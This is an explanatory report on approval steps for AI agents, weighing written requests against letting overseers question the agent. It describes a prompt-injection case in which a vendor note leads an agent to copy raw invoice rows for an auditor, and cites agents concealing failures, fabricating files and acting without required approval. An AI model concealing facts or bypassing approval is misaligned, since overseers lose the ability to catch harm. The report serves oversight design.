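# Should human overseers be able to question an AI agent before approving its action?

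## What is the choice between a written request and questioning the agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments. Some of these actions are difficult or impossible to undo, so many agents wait for a person, called the overseer, to approve or refuse them. The overseer is usually the user who set the task, and so has to supervise the work while wanting it finished.

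The overseer normally sees a written request, a fixed text that describes the proposed action above a few buttons. The overseer could instead question the agent and read its answers before deciding. Questioning lets the overseer ask for whatever the text left out, but it takes longer. The answers also come from the system whose proposal is under review, so they may reassure an overseer who had good reason to refuse.

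### How an approval step works

To send an email or delete a file, a language model produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments (a recipient, a file, a command). Ordinary software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, then carries out the call. The approval step comes after the model produces the call and before the harness executes it.

*Guardrails and human review*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes how a run pauses for approval. When a tool call needs review, the software records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns it with the saved state of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes from where it stopped. The developer can store the state and resume the run later, so a reviewer can take an hour to decide if necessary. The mechanism doesn't rule out a conversation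 before the decision.

The standard interfaces leave little room for questioning the agent, though. LangChain, whose toolkit many developers use to build agents, defines four replies to a paused tool call: approve it, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or respond. None lets a reviewer ask a question while the action stays on hold. LangChain reserves "respond" for cases where the agent has asked the user something, and warns developers not to use it for refusals because the agent would receive the message as a successful result.

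Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asks for approval through a written request. Before running a project's tests, for example, it displays a description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, a line noting that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, answer yes and stop further prompts for similar commands, or answer no. On most prompts the user can also attach a comment, but can't use it to question the agent before deciding. If the answer is yes, the software runs the action before passing the comment to the model. If the answer is no, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on working.

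Users can sometimes ask questions outside the approval prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a command for side questions that stay out of the main conversation. In a feature request titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the code editor Cursor asked for an explanation option on the approval prompt itself and described asking in the chat as the current workaround.

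### The invoice example

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices and then give an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

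A conventional written request would give the overseer something like "Send report.csv to the external auditor", perhaps with the name of the email tool and the address. This is accurate, the user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But because of the rows that went into the file, sending it would break a restriction the user stated at the start, and the request includes neither the rows nor the restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a step that looks permissible on its own completes something the user had forbidden.

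An overseer who could question the agent might get at the missing relation in several ways.

| Question to the agent | What an accurate answer would expose | Where the overseer could look instead |
|---|---|---|
| What does report.csv contain? | Individual invoice rows as well as, or in place of, totals | The file itself |
| Which files did you build it from? | The raw invoices | A log of files read and written |
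| Why does it contain rows when the instruction was totals only? | The vendor's note | The same log, which shows that the agent read the note but cannot prove that the note caused the copying |
| Could you send something that holds only the totals? | A safe way to finish the task | Nowhere, if no such file exists yet |

The table makes questioning look slightly more effective than it is, because whoever wrote it already knew what was wrong. An overseer who sees an ordinary file name has no particular reason to ask where the file came from, and the question about the rows makes sense only after the question about the contents has turned up something useful. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a pilot study of software that explains automated plans. Lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the designers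 had the interface suggest some.

A written request can also be more detailed than the one above. Hossain and colleagues compared four designs. The most basic gave a short description of the action, another added the exact arguments of the tool call, and a third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fullest combined the facts in the log into one statement above the buttons: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and approval would transfer it to the auditor. An overseer who reads that statement has the answers to the most important questions in the table without asking them. A fair test has to compare questioning with a request of this quality, because almost anything would improve on the most basic one.

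### What questioning is not

Many systems attach an explanation to the request. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents in which the software sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a "contextual rationale". This rationale may help, but it is part of the written request, so it is prepared before the overseer has any doubts and doesn't change in response to them. It can also be unclear whose words the overseer is reading, because a request can mix warnings from the harness with text from the agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) addresses this with a rule that the harness's own reason for stopping the action should come before anything the agent has written.

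In clarification, the agent asks the user for something it needs, such as a date or a preference. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) strictly separates this from approval. In its customer-service setting, a customer who answers a question about why they want to cancel has not yet authorized the cancellation. Separate software, which the agent does not control, then displays the exact action and its consequences. Only an exact confirmation of that display counts as authorization, and any other text returns to ordinary dialogue. The same separation would suit questioning, so that an overseer who writes "that makes sense" after an agent's answer would not be treated as having approved the action.

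Users can also question an agent after it has acted. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. In one case, Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval, but the only evidence for the reason was Claude's own answer. Questioning an agent afterwards can help a user change the settings or repair damage, but it cannot stop the action, and the agent's answer no longer affects whether its proposal goes ahead. Evidence from such cases therefore applies only in part to questioning before approval.

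### Three sources of risk

A written request can leave out the decisive fact for different reasons, and how much it helps to question the agent depends on the reason. Here, saying that an agent "knows" a fact means only that the fact is in the material it is working from and could appear in its answer.

The agent may have made a mistake it does not know about. Suppose it meant to write the totals to report.csv, wrote the wrong table, and never opened the result. If the overseer asks whether the file holds only totals, the agent will confidently say yes. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, ten address roughly this kind of error, treating the agent as benign but liable to invent things or follow planted instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an everyday example from coding. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving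 it authorizes whatever code the script contains, and an agent that has not read the script knows no more about its effects than the overseer does. Asking the agent to check, for example by opening the file and listing its columns, helps catch such mistakes much more than asking whether it is sure.

The agent may also know something that nobody asked it about. It copied the rows because of a request in the vendor's note, treated this as a normal part of the job, and described the next step in a format with no place for such details. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) study consequential choices that agents make during long tasks without telling the user. For example, an agent analysing data might drop incomplete records, which changes the population the analysis describes. The choice may be defensible, but the user would want to know about it. Part of their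 test material comes from real coding sessions in which users later objected to a decision the agent had already made, so the problem also occurs in real use. Questioning is most useful in this case, because the agent can readily answer if the overseer thinks to ask.

The remaining possibility is that the agent is concealing something. The vendor's note might have told it to keep quiet about the rows, or its training might have favoured wordings that win approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents covered up failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting sources or fabricating files. It also explains that developers could create this incentive unintentionally by training agents on the approvals of tired reviewers, who will approve confident, easily skimmed summaries more often than candid ones. If the agent is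 concealing something, a question alone may do more harm than good, because a false answer makes a misleading request more reassuring. Questioning becomes useful when the overseer can compare the answer with an independent record, meaning a log of the agent's actions made by software the agent does not write to.

The overseer cannot tell from the request which of these situations applies. An agent could write the same line about sending report.csv to the auditor whether it had the wrong table in its file, thought the rows unimportant or was hiding them. The answer "yes, only totals" rules out little, because an agent would give it if it were unaware of a mistake or deliberately concealing the rows. A study in which the agent is honest and well informed therefore measures how well questioning draws out what the agent knows but hasn't been asked about. It does not test questioning against unknown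 mistakes or deliberate concealment.

### How to tell whether an approval step works

Researchers need two figures to compare different kinds of approval steps. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals that overseers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals that they approve. A good approval step keeps the unsafe rate low and the legitimate rate high.

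Hossain and colleagues report both the unsafe and the legitimate approval rates because an overseer could get a perfect score on the first by refusing every request, or on the second by approving every request. Reporting both is especially important when studying questioning, which could simply make overseers warier. If questioning the agent lowered unsafe approvals from 40% to 30% and legitimate approvals from 90% to 80%, overseers might be refusing more of everything without having become much better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

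Interpreting an overseer's approval rates for harmful and harmless proposals also requires knowing what proportion of proposals are harmful. Take an overseer who approves 20% of harmful proposals and 85% of harmless ones. In an experiment with 1,000 proposals, half of them harmful, this overseer stops 400 harmful actions and wrongly refuses 75 harmless ones. If only ten of the 1,000 are harmful, the overseer stops eight and wrongly refuses about 149, or roughly nineteen needless refusals for each harmful action stopped. Few users would put up with that for long. Half of the proposals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, and they caution that rarer violations would bring habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that people have seen many times.

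Deciding what counts as harmful also takes judgment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes actions that go beyond the assigned task from actions the user would have wanted to be asked about. For example, booking an airport ride that the user requested is within the task, but some users would still want to confirm it. The invoice example is clear only because the user stated the restriction explicitly.

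### Three answers

One view is that overseers should be able to question the agent, because the person deciding is best placed to notice what they still need to know. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

A second answer is to give overseers better evidence that does not depend on the agent's account. The fullest request that Hossain and colleagues tested does this by taking its statement about the invoice rows from a record of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's description of them.

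The third answer is to move most single-action decisions from the overseer to automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces such a change for most individual and team plans, citing among other reasons that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI has a comparable automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex.

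These answers all draw on the same few minutes of a person's attention, but a system can combine them. Hossain and colleagues propose that software block the violations it can recognise and pass uncertain cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. Most of the questions an overseer might want to ask the agent would then be about cases that the record could not settle.

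## How often do written requests stop harmful actions?

An overseer can approve a harmful action because they didn't read the request, or because it left out information they needed. Questioning the agent might supply the missing information, but an overseer who hasn't read the request has no reason to ask anything. Recent experiments have produced both failures, at rates that varied widely with what the request contained and how many others came before it.

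### A dangerous command in plain sight

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

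The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check wrongly allowed, so adding a second review by these testers would have stopped about one in twenty of them. The check also blocked 800 commands that testers approved.

Testers also refused less often later in a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The automated check blocked about the same share throughout.

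The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do damage. The experiment covered only one rare threat. Anthropic also published it to justify a change to its product. It did not report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts, so their approval rate for unsafe prompts can't be compared with their approval rate for harmless ones.

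An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports worse results for the automated check. The check let through 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, some of which were in the test set because an employee had refused them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that for people who approve every action carefully, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". The 13.6% figure is therefore best read as an estimate for people working through a long run of prompts in a test. Careful reviewers of important actions could do much better.

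The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes in prose, which is the kind of material a human overseer would get by asking questions. Anthropic does this so that the agent's arguments can't lead the check to a bad decision. When the engineers restored the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, the check became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because both were restored at the same time, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's explanations, which may also affect a person differently from a language model.

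### Habituation

The lower refusal rate after many prompts fits research showing that people quickly habituate to security warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a sharp drop in visual processing at the second exposure.

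In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them a set of security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Responses in visual areas kept falling across the six viewings, and the danger described in the warnings did little to prevent this. Activity rose in regions that earlier research had linked to inattention, which they took as a sign of mind wandering.

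A field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured what people decide, which brain responses and viewing times don't show. It tracked people's responses to app permission warnings for three weeks. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially over that time, but it fell much more slowly, and remained high, among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

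An agent's permission prompts are likely to cause habituation because they come often, look alike, and nearly always concern harmless actions. Users learn that reading them rarely changes the decision. A dangerous command then appears in the same box as the harmless ones. An agent's answers to questions would vary more than a fixed prompt, so they might hold attention longer. But an overseer could get used to asking "Is this safe?" and skimming the reply, and the warning studies did not test conversations.

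### What approval rates in real use show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, because an overseer who read every word would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all were for harmless actions. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

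The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no request to read. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

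Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. There are good reasons to expect this, since plans arrive before the work starts, describe the whole approach in ordinary language, and come up less often than requests to run a command.

But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer may want a different library, a smaller change or an extra test, and rejecting the plan is a normal way to ask for one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommended that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. The two rejection rates combine these decisions. They also don't include a count of harmful plans or commands,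 so they can't show whether users who reject more plans are catching more problems.

Practitioners report more mixed habits than a 97% approval rate suggests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how careless they have become. One interviewee already asks the agent "why do you want to delete this?" before deletions, and prefers to delete the files by hand even when the reason is good.

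### Adding evidence to the request

Anyone who read the prompt in Anthropic's experiment could see the dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the request may leave out the fact the overseer needs to decide. Two thirds of their harmful proposals were like the invoice example, and an overseer could recognise the rest from the proposed action and its details.

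Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, were assigned to four kinds of written request, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful proposals, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Written request | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Median time per decision | Workload score (higher is more demanding) |
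|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the tool call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| User's original instruction and a chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Approvals of legitimate proposals fell by about six points from the first design to the last, while approvals of unsafe ones fell by about 31. The volunteers were therefore getting better at telling the two apart, and somewhat warier. The share who correctly answered questions about what they had read also rose, from 57.1% to 81.7%.

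Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two designs contained the same facts, but the fourth also stated the consequence and linked it to the supporting events. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated that this reorganisation reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with no effect. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. Organising the evidence saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, but workload hardly changed, and both detailed designs were much more tiring than the short description.

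The reorganised request did not help when a violation depended on a connection running through several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such harmful proposals whether they read the log or the reorganised version. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much. An overseer might do better by asking the agent about one link at a time, although a diagram of the chain might serve the same purpose without involving the agent.

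The experiment also assumed that the statement of consequences was correct. In a separate test without human participants, the software that generates the statement correctly flagged 107 of 120 harmful proposals, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. If the software misses a connection, even an attentive overseer will receive a request that lacks the decisive fact.

A fair experiment on questioning would give two groups of overseers the best available written request and let only one group question the agent. If overseers instead got a short description and could ask questions, a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 35% would not show that questioning improves on a good written request. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the chronological log did slightly better than that without any conversation. A fair experiment would also need many more people. With 20 volunteers per design,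 the interval for the last step was more than 23 points wide, and halving it would take roughly four times as many.

Time also needs to be accounted for. Overseers took more than twice as long per decision with the log as with the short description, and asking questions would add to that time (discussed later). If questioning helped only because overseers spent longer on each case, a written request with an enforced pause might work as well.

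### When people understand the request and approve anyway

More facts about an action don't help if overseers are content to approve it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The written requests used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved.

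One group decided on every action, taking about eight seconds per action on average. Its members approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. Their decisions varied sensibly with the content. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals of actions beyond the task are hard to call mistakes, since a user may welcome a helpful call they didn't request.

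Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as approval prompts instead of being settled beforehand, when they might have been under less pressure. They approved 133 of the 199 unassigned actions they were asked about, or about two thirds. In all, 148 unassigned actions went ahead in this group, including those 133.

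The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The researcher had added participants to the rules group late in recruitment, but the result was similar without them. A third group, which decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to it, also blocked more than the group with rules, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

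The study can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. Its requests already described the actions clearly, which limited what questioning could add. The answer to "What will you post?" would mostly have repeated the request. To learn more, an overseer would have had to ask a more pointed question, such as which part of the assigned task required a public post.

### Better displays and false confidence

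A request that is easier to check can also make people more confident in wrong decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had produced by searching the web. Half the answers were wrong. For some tasks, the participants used a standard trace, which showed the agent's actions step by step with screenshots. For others, they used a redesigned trace that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step.

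Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the redesigned display, compared with 271 seconds with the standard trace. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for the gain in speed is consistent with no effect, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it. Participants were also checking finished work rather than deciding whether to approve an action.

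The researchers based the display's annotations on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly stated in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. In the approval study, the statements of consequences came from recorded tool calls instead, and the volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with these statements than with the log. But the statements were always correct, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that deliberately includes wrong ones.

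Three of the 12 participants wanted to ask the agent about its justifications through a chat, which the researchers had removed from both displays. People who do have a chat can still be confidently wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and run the code and ask the agent follow-up questions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

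Everyone in that study could question the agent, so it can't show how much the questions helped. A warning may keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The groups were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the tasks.

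## Why might questions reveal what a written request leaves out?

People in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed defects even though they could ask questions, so being allowed to ask guarantees little. Computer scientists and economists have worked out when someone can learn the truth by questioning a better-informed party they have no reason to trust. Their results are theorems about idealised questioners, so whether they apply to an overseer depends on their assumptions.

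### Proofs by questioning

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs, contrasting proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class". Someone writing a book has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer only has to answer the questions students ask.

In their model, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier can do only a modest amount of computation, but can toss coins. A procedure counts as an interactive proof if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. The second condition means the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, only its own coin tosses.

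Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give a simple example involving graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming, which the verifier then checks. Showing that no renaming works is harder, and when Goldreich and colleagues published their method, nobody knew of a short written proof that would work for every such pair. Their method uses questions instead:

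1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier randomly renames the points of that graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier started from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the coin toss and rejects the claim if they disagree.

If the graphs differ in more than their names, the renamed copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If only the names differ, the copy could equally have come from either graph, so the prover has to guess and has a one in two chance of being right. The verifier tosses a new coin each round, so a false claim survives two rounds with probability 1/4 and ten rounds with probability 1/1024.

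That figure holds only if the prover can't see the coin, the verifier knows the right answer to every question, and the false claim puts the prover at risk of being caught in every round. An agent's false statement may be one that few checks would expose. Suppose an agent describes 40 files it wants to upload, and the description is wrong about one of them. An overseer who opens five files at random and compares them with the description has a one in eight chance of finding the error.

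Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that interactive proofs, which use this kind of questioning, cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Short written proofs that a verifier can check quickly cover a class called NP, which complexity theorists generally believe is smaller, though they haven't proved it. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. The obvious written proof would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent.

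### Why the questions must be unpredictable

Questioning loses its extra power if the verifier makes no random choices, as *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) explains. A prover that knows how the verifier chooses its questions can work out the first one, prepare an answer, work out the next, and continue to the end. It can then hand over the whole conversation as a document. The verifier can check the document as easily as it could have held the conversation, so a written certificate can prove anything the conversation could.

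Arora and Barak illustrate the value of randomness with Marla, who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, her friend Arthur puts Coke in one unmarked cup and Pepsi in another, choosing their positions at random. They repeat the test 50 times. If Arthur always put the Coke on the left, Marla could get every answer right without tasting anything.

An overseer who asks the same five questions before every approval is in a similar position to the verifier without a coin, because developers could put the answers in the written request, as Hossain and colleagues did with the statement about the invoice rows. An unpredictable question can test whether the agent is describing a file it never opened. The overseer could pick a row number at random, ask the agent what that row of report.csv contains, and check the file. An agent that hadn't opened the file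 would have to do so or risk being caught. Private knowledge can serve the same purpose as a coin. An overseer who has seen in an independent record that the agent read a vendor's note can ask what the note said and compare the answer with the note itself.

The overseer doesn't have to keep the method secret. Arora and Barak present a theorem that any interactive proof with hidden coin tosses has a counterpart, at most two messages longer, in which the verifier reveals each toss as it makes it. The prover must not know the tosses in advance. An organisation could therefore announce that its overseers check random rows, and the checks would still be useful.

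The theorem about predictable questions concerns only what a verifier can establish. A predictable question can still help an overseer understand an unfamiliar command or avoid reading a long log. Overseers also want to know many things that no coin toss or file could confirm, such as whether the user would be happy for the auditor to see a supplier's name.

### When the agent can stay silent or lie

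Economists have studied how the informed party's interests affect similar conversations. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more if the customer buys more. He can withhold any of the data but can't misreport them, perhaps because the customer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure costs nothing and the customer can tell when something is withheld, the customer should assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very bad, so his best response is to disclose everything.

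Suppose three salesmen, one with a good product, one with a middling product and one with a bad product, all say nothing about quality, and customers assume each product is average. The salesman with the good product gains by speaking up. Customers then think less of the two who are still silent, so the one with the middling product speaks up too, and customers come to take silence as a sign of a bad product.

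If a written request to send report.csv has no field for the file's contents, the overseer can't infer anything from their absence. But if the overseer asks whether the file includes individual invoice rows, an evasive answer is a warning. This only works if the agent can't lie and the overseer knows the agent has the answer. If the agent might not know, the overseer can't treat "I'm not sure" as an admission that the rows are there. The overseer can partly fix this by telling the agent to open the file and answer again.

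Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a sender can send freely and the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the two sides want nearly the same thing, cheap talk can convey information, but only roughly. Suppose a manager has to choose a number from 0 to 100. An adviser knows the best number but would like the manager to go ten higher. The manager considers every number equally likely to be the best.

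The adviser can't credibly report the exact number, because if the manager believed the report, the adviser would have a reason to add ten. The adviser can credibly say only whether the best number is above or below 30. The manager then chooses the middle of the range, which is 15 after hearing "below" and 65 after hearing "above". If the best number is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the adviser has no reason to misreport. If the adviser wanted the manager to choose a number 25 or more above the best one, nothing the adviser said would be credible.

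An agent that seeks approval regardless of the facts has a worse conflict of interest than this adviser. It would give whichever answer wins approval, whether the action was harmful or harmless, so an overseer who understood this would learn nothing from the answer. Agents don't necessarily behave this way, and a later section discusses the empirical question of how often they do.

More conversation can help even when nobody can check the answers. *The Art of Conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) studies experts and decision makers who exchange several rounds of messages, some of which both sides send at the same time. Because neither side controls the outcome of the simultaneous exchange, the expert can't be sure how the rest of the conversation will go, which can make it worthwhile to reveal more than in a single report. The result applies only if the expert's interests are not too far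 from the decision maker's. It also requires a carefully designed exchange with simultaneous messages, whereas in an ordinary chat the agent reads each question before replying.

Talking to a speaker who always wants approval can be useful if the listener can check even one fact. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a listener who can verify only one aspect of a request. Suppose a request has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and deserves approval if they total at least 100.

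| What the listener does | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Approves or refuses everything | 1/2 |
| Checks the first score and approves if it is at least 50 | 1/4 |
| Lets the speaker choose which score to check and approves if it is at least 66⅔ | 1/6 |

The speaker naturally picks the higher score. The listener allows for this by requiring that score to be higher, and makes fewer mistakes than when checking a score without the speaker's help.

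The example assumes that a good score can make up for a bad one, which is rarely true of harmful actions. Sending invoice rows to an auditor is a violation even if the auditor's address is correct. If the agent could choose which fact the overseer checked, it would choose the address. When one bad fact can make an action harmful, the overseer should choose what to check, preferably in a way the agent can't predict.

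### How much a reassuring answer is worth

When the overseer can't check an answer, how useful it is depends on how much more often the agent gives that answer for harmless requests than for harmful ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the overseer asks one question about each request, and the agent gives a reassuring answer for 95% of the harmless ones, or 931 of 980.

If the agent also gives a reassuring answer for 40% of the harmful requests, the overseer hears 939 reassuring answers, eight of them about harmful actions. A reassuring answer then lowers the risk that the action is harmful from 2% to about 0.85% (8/939). If the agent is concealing harm and gives a reassuring answer for 90% of the harmful requests, 18 of 949 reassuring answers are about harmful actions, and the risk falls only to about 1.9%.

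| Harmful requests that get a reassuring answer | Risk before asking | Risk after a reassuring answer | Risk after a worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.85% | 19.7% (12 of 61) |
| 90% | 2% | 1.9% | 3.9% (2 of 51) |

These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that questioning could reduce harm through the worrying answers. An overseer who was prepared to approve a request with a 2% risk will also approve one with a 0.85% risk, so a reassuring answer makes the overseer more confident but doesn't change the decision. An overseer who refused after every worrying answer would stop 12 harmful actions and 49 harmless ones in the first case, but only two harmful actions and 49 harmless ones in the second.

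If the agent reassured the overseer about every harmful request, only harmless requests would get a hesitant reply. The risk after a reassuring answer would therefore rise slightly, to 2.1%, and an overseer would be wrong to feel safer after hearing one.

Asking again may not help either. If the answers in the first case were independent, two reassuring answers would cut the risk to about 0.36%. But an agent that has missed an error in the file, or is hiding it, will probably give the same answer twice, so the risk would stay near 0.85%. Asking again does help in the graph example, because the verifier tosses a new coin for each question and the prover's earlier answers don't help it answer the next one.

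### Adding an opponent

Questioning an agent only works if the overseer thinks of the right question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving that job to a second AI system. The two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because only one can win, each has a reason to bring up what the other left out.

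"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have thought Bali obviously better at first, because they forgot about the passport, and obviously worse after Alice's objection, because they didn't know about the faster service. Each debater supplies a fact that the judge wouldn't have known to ask for.

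The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. They also proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge that can do only modest computation. Shamir found that questioning a single prover can settle the same class of problems. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a questioner with limited computing power and random questions can match a game against a clever opponent. In principle, then, good random questions can replace a second expert. But Shamir's method applies to precisely stated mathematical problems, and an overseer asking about invoices has no equivalent method.

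The debate theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for real systems. They designed debate mainly for training, so that a system that had learned to win honestly could later answer without an opponent. They point out that debate needs some evidence that can't be false. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. For an approval decision, an independent record could provide that evidence.

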